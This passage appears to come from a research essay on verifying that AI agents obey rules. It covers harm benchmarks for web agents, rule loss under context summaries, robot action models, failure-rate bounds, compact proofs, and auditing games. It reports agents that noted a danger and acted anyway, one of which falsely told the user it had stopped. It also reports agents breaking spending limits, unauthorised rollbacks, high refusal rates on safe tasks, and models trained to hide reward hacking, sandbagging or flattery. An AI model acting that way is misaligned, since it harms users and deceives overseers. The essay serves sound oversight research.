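Where the warning appears matters more than who gives it. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caused harm in 14% of runs when the user quoted the requester's sentence, and in 58% when the same sentence was in the requester's email. Part of the reason may be how long each stays in the context. The agent keeps a text record of its replies and actions, but only the current screenshot and the two before it. In the paper's illustrated spa run, the email is open at step 2 and the final review page appears at step 6. By then the email has dropped out of the context, while the user's instruction presumably remains.

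### Agents that wrote down the conflict

The agents opened the page with the fact about the person in at least 99.3% of runs. Zhou and colleagues then showed five model configurations all of a task's pages at once and asked whether to proceed. With thinking enabled, the models answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the safe ones. When the same models acted as agents, 81–89% of the harmful bookings they confirmed were on tasks where they had answered "stop".

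That last figure is high partly because the models answered "stop" on nearly every harmful task. Comparing what a model did after each answer is more informative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking carried out the harm in 48% of the tasks where it had answered "stop" and in 93% of the 29 where it had answered "proceed". The judgement and the action are therefore related, though the tasks with a "proceed" answer may also have been harder.

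Agents often wrote down the conflict during the task. DeepSeek-1017 with thinking did so in 81–87% of the runs in which it went on to cause harm. In one run, someone asked it to order a flammable paraffin-based ointment for a man who smokes in bed. At step 2, the agent wrote that it shouldn't carry out the task. Three steps later it placed the order, and in its final message to the user it claimed that it had stopped before confirming.

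These percentages are shares of the harmful runs. DeepSeek-1017 caused harm in about 15% of all runs at this setting, so it wrote down the conflict and confirmed anyway in about 13% of all runs. It stopped and asked the user in 52%, nearly always after writing down the conflict. After writing down the conflict, then, it stopped about four times as often as it confirmed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse, writing down the conflict and confirming anyway in at least 33% of runs and stopping to ask in 32%.

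The agent wrote "this is dangerous" and then confirmed the paraffin order. By then its warning was no longer in the context, because the software didn't send the agent's reasoning from earlier steps back to it. The case therefore isn't clear evidence of a conclusion failing to affect an action.

Zhou and colleagues tested for this by replaying runs up to the review page and asking the agent whether to submit. When the fact about the person was on the review page, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered "stop" in 29% of harmful tasks without thinking and 45% with thinking. When it had read the fact earlier in an email, it answered "stop" in only 2–14%. They conclude that agents mostly fail to carry the fact forward, and less often override it at the last click. Many agents therefore seem to have lost the fact by the time they click, although the paper's subtitle says that they "know the harm" and commit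 it anyway.

They also argue that the missing reasoning can't explain the main result, because the harmful rate was still 39–63% when the client's record was on screen at confirmation. But that record contains only one of the two facts. The other, the water temperature, was on an earlier page, which may also have dropped out of the three screenshots.

### Low harm rates and unfinished work

Zhou and colleagues also tested proprietary models, which almost never carried out the harmful tasks. The first three columns in the table describe these tasks.

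| Configuration | Harmful action | Stopped and named a risk | Never finished | Safe twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 0.7% | 87.3% | 0.9% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 60.0% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 57.3% | 26.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 2.7% | 94.7% | 24.2% |

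Claude Opus 5.5 detected the danger. It usually stopped and explained why, and it named a risk in only 16% of the safe twins. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort was safe mainly because it kept revisiting the same pages until it reached the 40-step limit. Claude Opus 5 at high effort had the same harmful rate of 0.2%, but it stopped and named a risk in most runs.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the failure was specific to safety by replacing the physical danger in 47 of their 150 rules with an ordinary limit, such as a booking cap of £250. These rules are closer to the payment agent's task. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with thinking. On the matching safety tasks, the rates were 82.3% and 52.6%. So facts on screen often fail to affect the action even when nobody is in danger, though safety facts affect it somewhat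 more often.

But some of these violations may have been deliberate. When the user stated the limit, the agent still broke it in 61.0% of runs without thinking and 38.5% of runs with thinking. In over 60% of those violations, its final message mentioned the limit, so it had apparently treated the budget as negotiable. A company can't assume that an agent that has noticed a "$500" limit will treat it as strict.

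### What activations would add

Zhou and colleagues inferred recognition from the models' answers and written reasoning, without measuring activations. The answers came from separate runs, in which the models saw every page at once and a question prompted them to look for a problem. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what drives the action.

Qwen3.8-27B, one of the tested models, has open weights. A researcher could train probes for the fact about the person, the fact about the booking and the conflict between them, then read all three at the review page without asking the model anything. If both facts were present but not the conflict, the model had failed to combine them. Copying the conflict into that run would show whether the agent would have stopped had it made the connection. If the conflict was present, the researcher could replace its value with the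 one from the safe twin and see whether the agent became more inclined to confirm. The twins suit this test because they differ in a single fact, and the replays let the researcher edit the run at the exact step where the agent confirms.

### When a summary leaves out the rule

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed rules from the context. They ran 1,800 simulated workplace tasks with five models. In one task, the agent must prepare to roll a company's software back to an earlier version, then wait for the release owner's approval. Partway through, the software that runs the agent replaces the history with a summary, and a tool for carrying out the rollback becomes available.

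Agents took no unauthorised actions in 100 runs across four kinds of task when they had the full history, and none in 100 runs when they had a summary that kept the rules. When the summary left out the rules, they took unauthorised actions in 87 of 100 runs.

The 87% comes from four tasks with particularly high violation rates. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the violation rate was 0% with the rules in view and 62% without them, ranging from 30% to 92% between models. But in an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents broke visible rules in 9% of the 300 runs where the forbidden action was available.

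These agents failed because they no longer had the rule in context, which is a different cause from model B's. A probe for "this needs approval" might correctly find nothing. If model A paid a $720 invoice because it had lost the rule, the payment would not be evidence against the transmission claim about that model. The repair belongs in the software that builds the context. Ying and colleagues recommend storing permissions, prohibitions and stopping conditions separately from the task history, so that compaction can't remove them.

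The researchers left out the rules deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary summaries omit them. A company can measure that by checking each summary against its list of rules, without looking inside the model.

### Instructions that barely move a robot arm

Robots also act over many steps, and researchers have examined the internals of some of the models that control them. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tested whether changing the instruction changes the command. They kept the image and the robot's position fixed and changed, for example, "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". The main model was OpenVLA, whose command consists of seven numbers. They measured the difference between the old command a and the new command a′ as

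D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖,

where σ contains the standard deviation of each of the seven numbers. A command counted as changed if D exceeded the 95th percentile for mere rewordings of the same instruction. About 5% of rewordings therefore pass the threshold by construction.

OpenVLA's command changed in only 6.8% of 600 tests in which the instruction named a different object. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8% to 8.8%, so the command may change no more often for a different object than for a reworded instruction. When the instruction described the object by its position, such as "to the right of the black bowl", the command changed in 7.7% of tests. Another model, Octo, changed its command in 42.7% and 37.5% of cases respectively, so the weakness varies between models.

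The paper compares OpenVLA's figures with target recovery of 100% and 95.8%, but those scores came from a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL. They show that the instructions were clear, not that OpenVLA had represented them. To test for that, Jin and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA's activations. The probes always identified a named object, even without the image, so they may only have detected the word. The test with positions is more convincing because the probes followed the change of target in all 180 test pairs, compared with 59% without the image and 66% with shuffled images. OpenVLA's command changed in only 9.4% of those 180 pairs.

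To test whether OpenVLA uses this information, Jin and colleagues copied activations at layer 16 from the run with the new instruction into the run with the old one, for 100 pairs. The command changed in 7% of cases, but the new instruction itself changed it in only 8%, and a patch is unlikely to do more than the whole instruction. A better test would start with pairs where the new instruction redirects the arm. Jin and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable.

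The command still changed in only 4.5% of the 44 examples where the directions to the two objects differed by more than 45 degrees, which suggests that similar first movements don't fully explain why it changed so rarely. Jin and colleagues also ran 300 pairs of 20-step trials with a version of OpenVLA trained on similar tasks. The arm approached the new target in 70% of trials with the new instruction, but in 80% with the old one. The first movement had some predictive value, since the arm went on to approach the new target in 87% of trials when that movement pointed towards it, compared with 57% when it pointed towards the wrong object.

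OpenVLA also largely ignored prohibitions. When Jin and colleagues left the instruction blank, asked for something impossible or told the robot not to pick up the object, its command stayed close to the original in 92.7% of cases. An external checker reduced this to 2.8% while letting through 94% of normal commands. The checker withheld only 78% of commands when the invalid instructions had more varied wording.

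### Small internal changes with large effects

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two newer robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* In both, a vision-language network processes the scene and the instruction, and a second network, the "action expert", generates the movement. The researchers took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, or removing the text.

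At each layer of the action expert, they compared the activations for the original and altered instructions. They estimated how much restoring the original activations would change the error in the predicted movement. They also measured the overall similarity of the two sets of activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when their geometry is the same.

In GR00T, swapping "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on the movement but changed CKA comparatively little. This makes sense if the model represents left and right along a few directions in activation space. CKA measures the overall similarity of activations, so a shift along those directions may barely change it, even if the shift determines where the arm goes. If r occupies a single direction in the payment model, a monitor that tracks overall similarity could miss a change in r for the same reason.

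Wulff and Cangelosi also argue that a changed representation need not change behaviour. This is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it for π0.5, whose activations stayed fairly stable under most of the alterations. They also didn't run the predicted movements on a robot. They compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so the results show that language influences the predicted movements, but they don't show that the robot follows the altered instruction.

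The study also has a practical warning for anyone who wants to test many steps. Patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, so researchers often use a cheaper estimate called *attribution patching*:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · ∇M.

Here M is the quantity being measured, such as the error in the movement, and ∇M is its rate of change with respect to the activations in the altered run. The estimate assumes that a large edit acts like a small one scaled up. This assumption fails for Model A, which refuses when its score exceeds 3.7. At a score of 1.4, a tiny change has no effect on the action, so the estimate is zero, but patching in a score of 4.4 changes the action from paying to refusing.

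Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimates against real patching on a selection of layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. A verifier therefore has to check the estimates on each model before relying on them.

### What to record at each step

For the payment agent, a verifier should save the following at every step:

- the exact context the model received, after any truncation or summary, and a list of what the software removed;
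- probe readings for the limit, the amount, the total already paid for the request, and r, at the token where the model begins its tool call;
- Y, the model's score for refusing minus its score for paying, which can reveal that the limit is losing influence before the action changes;
- the complete tool call, whether other software blocked it, and its effect on the account;
- the model version, the sampling settings and the state of the environment, so that someone can replay the step.

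Saving activations at one token per step takes little storage. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one token's residual stream takes up about 0.2 megabytes across all layers at two bytes per number, or 80 megabytes for 400 steps. Saving every token of a 20,000-token context would take 4 gigabytes for a single step. Saving the context and recomputing the activations when needed is more practical.

The most useful steps to edit are those where r first becomes readable, those where it disappears, and every step that moves money. At each of these, the verifier sets r to true and to false in separate replays and lets each one run to the end of the task, because the agent may refuse a payment at step 9 and then make it in two parts at steps 10 and 11. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues replayed 3,094 runs on simulated websites without any of them diverging. A real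 bank account can't be reset, so the company would need a simulated copy of its payment system.

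## From tested inputs to all inputs

Replays show what the agent does only on the tasks someone chose to replay, but the claims about the payment limit cover every x in X, including invoices that nobody has sent yet. A verifier can sample invoices to estimate how often the model fails, or try to prove from the weights that it can't fail.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent handles 300 over-limit invoices, drawn independently at random, and refuses them all. If its true failure rate were p, it would do this with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. In general, n clean runs give a bound of about

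−ln(α) / n,

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. For 300 runs, the 99% bound is about 1.5%. Medical researchers do similar calculations for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

At a million runs a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even that rate would produce about one failure a day at this volume.

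The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If model D's rare invoice x\* makes up one in a billion invoices, three million random test invoices have a 0.3% chance of including it. But anyone who discovers its reference number can send it every day. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that more runs don't remove this problem.

A language model's output is also partly random, so one run may not show how it handles even a single input. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always produced the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

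An automated judge scored these answers. Even if it wrongly flagged only one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. But only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo 3 7B, so the judge's error rate on that model must be much lower. Unless the judge does far worse on Llama, most of Llama's increase is real. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a bound for one wording may not hold for another.

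Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to deployment. They estimate each query's probability of producing a bad response and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. The method helps when risky queries become gradually more extreme as the sample grows. It wouldn't detect x\*, because D's failure probability is zero on every other invoice, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

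### Turning an explanation into a proof

The toy models' formulas show, without any runs, whether a model can pay when r is true. A's formula, t ∧ ¬r, rules this out, while D's contains an explicit exception for x\*. A real network doesn't come with a formula, but an explanation of its mechanism might serve the same purpose.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare the proofs with the models' actual performance.

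A proof can establish that a model answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly. A program computes b from the weights, and a separate mathematical argument shows that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model with the same architecture. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The explanation only guides the calculation, so a wrong one makes b too low but never too high. An auditor can therefore accept the proof without deciding which of several fitting explanations is true.

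Ignoring small terms that depend on position, the model's score for answering j is

score(j) = Σᵢ aᵢ V(tᵢ, j) + U(q, j).

Here tᵢ is the i-th number in the input and aᵢ is the share of attention it receives. V(tᵢ, j) is how much attending to tᵢ raises the score for answering j. The last number, q, also affects the score directly through U. Gross and colleagues found that the model attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and attending fully to a number raises its score about 21.7 above that of the average alternative.

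We can use these averages to estimate how the model handles particular inputs. For (12, 5, 39, 40), about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and 23% to 39, so 40 leads by roughly (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or 12 points. For (39, 39, 39, 40), the three 39s together receive 47% and 40 receives 53%. The lead is only about 1.5, and the entries of U, which average 2.5 in size, could reverse it. Inputs where the second-largest number is close to the largest and appears several times therefore need particular care in a proof.

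### How understanding shortens the proof

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% over 151 models trained from different random starting points, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The next proof, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For a given largest and last number, if the model answers correctly whenever the remaining positions contain only those two numbers and copies of one other, it also answers correctly when the remaining positions mix several numbers. To certify (12, 5, 40, 39), for instance, the proof checks sequences such as (12, 12, 40, 39) and (5, 5, 40, 39). There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of largest, last and other number, with a few possible counts for each.

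The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Attention depends very little on the last number, so these proofs group all third numbers well below the largest and assume the worst copying behaviour found in the group. They assume the worst value of the direct term U separately.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
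| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct term | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Running every input takes about four million times as much compute as the cubic proof, whose bound is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. The proof leaves about 787,000 inputs unproven, though the models get only about 13,000 of them wrong on average. For a payment limit, every unproven input is a possible violation. But the proof certifies inputs individually, so a verifier could in principle run the model on only the unproven ones.

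### Where the approximation error enters

A proof loses accuracy when it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a model's lead for the right answer is f(y) + g(y), where y is a property of the input that equals either 1 or 2. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is 8, so the lead is 8. When y = 2, f is 10 and g is −1, so the lead is 9. The model is therefore always right, but a proof that adds the minimum of f to the minimum of g gets 0 + (−1) = −1 and can't certify this.

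The correction moves the part of g that varies with y into f before taking the minimum. In this example, that gives the exact answer, 8. In the sub-cubic proof, it raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. The researcher can do this only after learning which parts vary with which inputs, so a better understanding of the model allows a tighter bound.

Errors also accumulate when a proof simplifies several matrices. The matrix that determines attention consists almost entirely of one pattern, "attend to larger numbers", which is about 620 times stronger than the next. That matrix is the product of four others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They call these errors *structureless* because nobody has a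 short explanation for why they mostly cancel.

In the earlier test of a GPT-2 circuit, researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, but a proof has to use the most damaging values possible. It therefore has to account for D's detector for x\*, which averaging can hide. Until someone shows that the detector is harmless, whoever writes the proof must assume that it will cause a wrongful payment. Having to assume the worst also makes proofs hard to scale, because most of a large network is unexplained.

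Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2026) does this for simple networks without attention. The method uses the weights to calculate approximate means, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations, layer by layer, without running any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer.

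That is encouraging for estimating rare failures, but the networks had random weights and random Gaussian inputs, and trained networks may be much harder. An estimate also doesn't guarantee worst-case behavior, so it could miss an exception like x\*.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

People had to write the early compact proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to scaling and proposes generating proofs from a *crosscoder*. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes activations at many layers with one shared set of features. The paper also reports that 2025 work on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, used more detailed explanations to get tighter bounds without longer proofs.

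The crosscoder proof bounds the error ε after each layer l:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the difference between two activation vectors, and δₗ is the error added by describing the layer with crosscoder features. Suppose Kₗ is 2 and δₗ is 0.01 at every layer. After 28 layers, as in Qwen 2.5 7B, the bound on the error is about 2.7 million. The true error may be tiny, but this method can't prove that.

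The paper tested the method on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bound was informative for a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately) but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature reduced this interaction. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in the layer shown in the paper, up from 10% before this training.

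Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained formal bounds for larger models, but on a narrower question. They asked how far a sparse autoencoder, or a similar network that imitates an MLP layer, can depart from the model it describes when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They worked mainly on GPT-2, with some results for models as large as Llama 3.2 1B.

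In layer 1 of GPT-2, a proof shows that the autoencoder's error typically stays below 1 on every coordinate of the residual stream. Replacing words with synonyms changed the residual stream by about as much, so an error of this size matters. The proven limit on the error grew in later layers. This wasn't just a weakness of the proof, because the largest errors found by direct search also grew.

Training the autoencoder to be easier to verify cut the proven error at layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 under every allowed change of wording. Some of this shortfall may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

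These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff drew a region around activations from sample inputs and proved the bound inside it. Some allowed wordings might produce activations outside that region. To join the layers into one proof, each layer's output region must fit inside the next layer's input region, and at layer 6 the regions are still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining parts of the model to make this easier, but in general, training against an internal measure can make that measure stop tracking what it originally did.

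For vision models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full network on every input in a continuous region. Its method can also prove that they still agree when activations outside the circuit are replaced with any values in a stated range. Earlier circuit tests tried only particular replacements.

None of this work proves that a language model used as an agent obeys a rule. Useful compact proofs about whole transformers still cover only toy tasks. For small language models, researchers have informative bounds on single layers.

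### Rice's theorem and a finite network

Some critics argue that such guarantees are impossible in principle. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. A checker that could judge every program would have to settle this question and every other question of whether a search ever ends.

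Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no verifier for highly general AI can at once be infallible, approve every safe system and finish in a reasonable time.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that always refuses is easy to prove safe. The company needs a proof about one payment model, not a method that works for every program.

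A fixed network with a limited context also has only finitely many inputs. If it writes a limited number of tokens, each run must end, so checking every input would settle whether the model ever breaks the limit. Checking them all is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of just 100 tokens.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a chosen output. Searching for x\* is a problem of this kind. When inputs can be arbitrarily long, the problem is undecidable for sufficiently expressive encoders. Limiting input length makes it decidable, but in one important case it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real computers use, also makes it decidable, but solving it may take an enormous amount of time.

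Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable, but cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. He thinks this matters because an AI that rewrites itself might become any of those structures, and no general method can predict whether its next version will still be safe. This is a serious problem for self-modifying systems, but a company that deploys fixed weights can avoid it by verifying each new version before using it, as long as that verification is tractable.

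Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can always decide whether a program follows a rule about its first T steps, but any checker that is always right must run for nearly T steps on some programs. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, and he concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker. Trained networks aren't random programs, so they could still be difficult, but the theorem gives no reason to assume they are hard to check.

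Another option is to use a verifier that rejects some safe systems. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and leaves the other cases open. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, likewise argue that developers should build systems from operations already proven safe and make sure they always halt, instead of verifying an arbitrary model afterwards. A company that did this would deploy only models proven safe, and with present methods it would have to reject every capable language model.

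### Agents with outside memory

An agent that can store and reread unlimited notes is no longer a finite system with a fixed context. In theory, it could carry out any computation, including the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Rice's theorem then rules out a general method for deciding whether such agents will ever make a forbidden payment.

But each decision still comes from a finite network processing a finite context. If a verifier could prove that no context makes the model emit a payment above $500, the agent would never emit one, however long it ran and whatever it had stored. The verifier wouldn't have to predict the agent's notes, because the proof would cover every context they could produce.

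This works only for rules that a single step can break. To cover split payments, software outside the model would have to put the correct running total into every context. An agent that can write and run its own code could also write a script that makes the payment, so someone would have to check the script too, which is the problem Pérez-Acle analyses.

### The complex-systems objection

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a different objection, that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the mind, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out almost everything, probably including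 the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The essay also cites work from 2023, when researchers at DeepMind spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla handled one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these explained less when the task's format changed slightly. The essay recommends working from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons, and says such methods have already made models more honest and more resistant to attacks.

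The argument about unusual cases is strong, and Gross and colleagues' results partly support it. Even for a tiny transformer, shorter proofs gave much weaker bounds. But a computer can check a proof that is too long for a person to follow, and the proof doesn't have to explain the whole model. A proof of the payment limit can leave the model's knowledge of French history unexplained, provided it shows that this knowledge can't cause a payment.

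The recommended alternative, reading and steering patterns of activity, has the same weakness with unusual cases. Researchers found the harmfulness and refusal directions with these methods, which they test on samples. The methods may improve a model's behaviour considerably, but they can't rule out x\*.

Supporters of formal methods reply that debugging doesn't require a complete explanation. Engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. Similarly, an exact description of one circuit on a restricted set of inputs could show that, for those inputs, the circuit never bypasses a check. If the description is wrong, a formal search can find an input that refutes it. Several such descriptions can coexist without forming a single account of the model.

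This reply offers no guarantee for unrestricted inputs, so its value depends on whether the company can keep the model's inputs within the restricted set. Suppose software accepts invoices only in a fixed template, with one of 1,000 vendors and an amount of up to $10,000 in whole cents. That allows a billion invoices. With random sampling turned off, 100 machines that each handled 100 invoices a second could test them all in just over a day, and would find x\* if it is among them.

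A free-text note of 20 tokens would raise the number of possible invoices to about 10¹⁰³, far too many to test. The verifier would then have to prove from the weights that no note can turn a refusal into a payment.

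## Audits of models with planted rules and of released models

Nobody can yet prove that a capable agent obeys a payment limit, so a company has to rely on probes, edits and searches, which can all be wrong. Researchers measure how often that happens by testing their methods on models whose rules they already know because they built or trained them in.

### Networks with a known circuit

Hand-built networks, like the one Geiger and colleagues made to compare shapes, have a known algorithm but are tiny. For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to solve the two-name task with a circuit they had chosen. They know which connections belong to that circuit, so they can use AUROC to score how well a search method ranks those connections above the others.

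The benchmark's other four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, have no known circuit. For these, Mueller and colleagues keep a proposed circuit C, replace everything else with activations from a contrasting input, and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the right answer's score minus the score of the answer that would be right for the contrasting input, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for N, 0 for ∅ and 3 for the proposed circuit, then f is 0.75.

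They calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and derive two scores. The first is the area under f, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between f and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the full network, including its faults. A circuit that omits a harmful component might lead by 5 points, giving an f of 1.25, which improves the first score but worsens the second. The second score is the better guide for auditing a payment limit, because the auditor wants to find components that push towards forbidden payments, and the first score rewards circuits that leave them out.

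The benchmark also tests whether methods can locate a given variable in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse-autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. Distributed alignment search needs labelled examples, which a company that knows its own limit can supply. On the two-name task, the private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, so a map that works only for the public names should fail. The other tasks are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. No task involves a prohibition, so the scores don't measure how well a method would find a rule against paying.

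### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, training a model to hold and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the task intended. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. A team also can't play again once it has learned the answer. In a separate 2025 game about models that deliberately underperformed, auditors who could only query the models couldn't tell which ones did.

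*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which makes the audit repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, by having them imitate evasive answers or by penalising confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

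The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses one extra tool and then makes ten guesses. Another AI model decides whether any guess is right. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
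| Many varied openings forced on the reply | no | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Five of the tools use activations. On average, they raised the success rate for only one of the four groups of models, those trained on documents without the penalty, from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate stayed near 34% for models trained on conversations without the penalty, and fell by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points for the two groups trained with the penalty.

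Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor result. Steered models often produced false confessions, which led the auditor to pursue faults the models didn't have. The published figures imply that the other four tools raised success by about 3 points on average across all 56 models, far less than the 22.5 points gained by generating varied texts.

The comparison probably understates what internal access can do. With three of the five tools, the auditor saw activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback, appears only when the user claims to be an Anthropic researcher. No internal tool helped the auditor find it, but sampling the user's next message revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The mechanism may have been inactive on the generic prompts, as Model D's detector was on ordinary invoices.

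Internal tools helped where the signal was active. Chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. The auditing agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. When it audited the model that hard-coded test results, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

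All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an audit would accuse a clean model, and an auditor with ten guesses can make nine false accusations and still win. The auditor also has to identify only what a model does, whereas the transmission claim is about which representation controls that behaviour. A company would need two error rates, which a benchmark for the payment limit could estimate by training several hundred models like A, B and C, then counting how many of the Bs and Cs pass the verifier's tests and how many of the As fail. If 300 models that don't transmit the rule all failed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong passes would be about 1% for models made in the same way.

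### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

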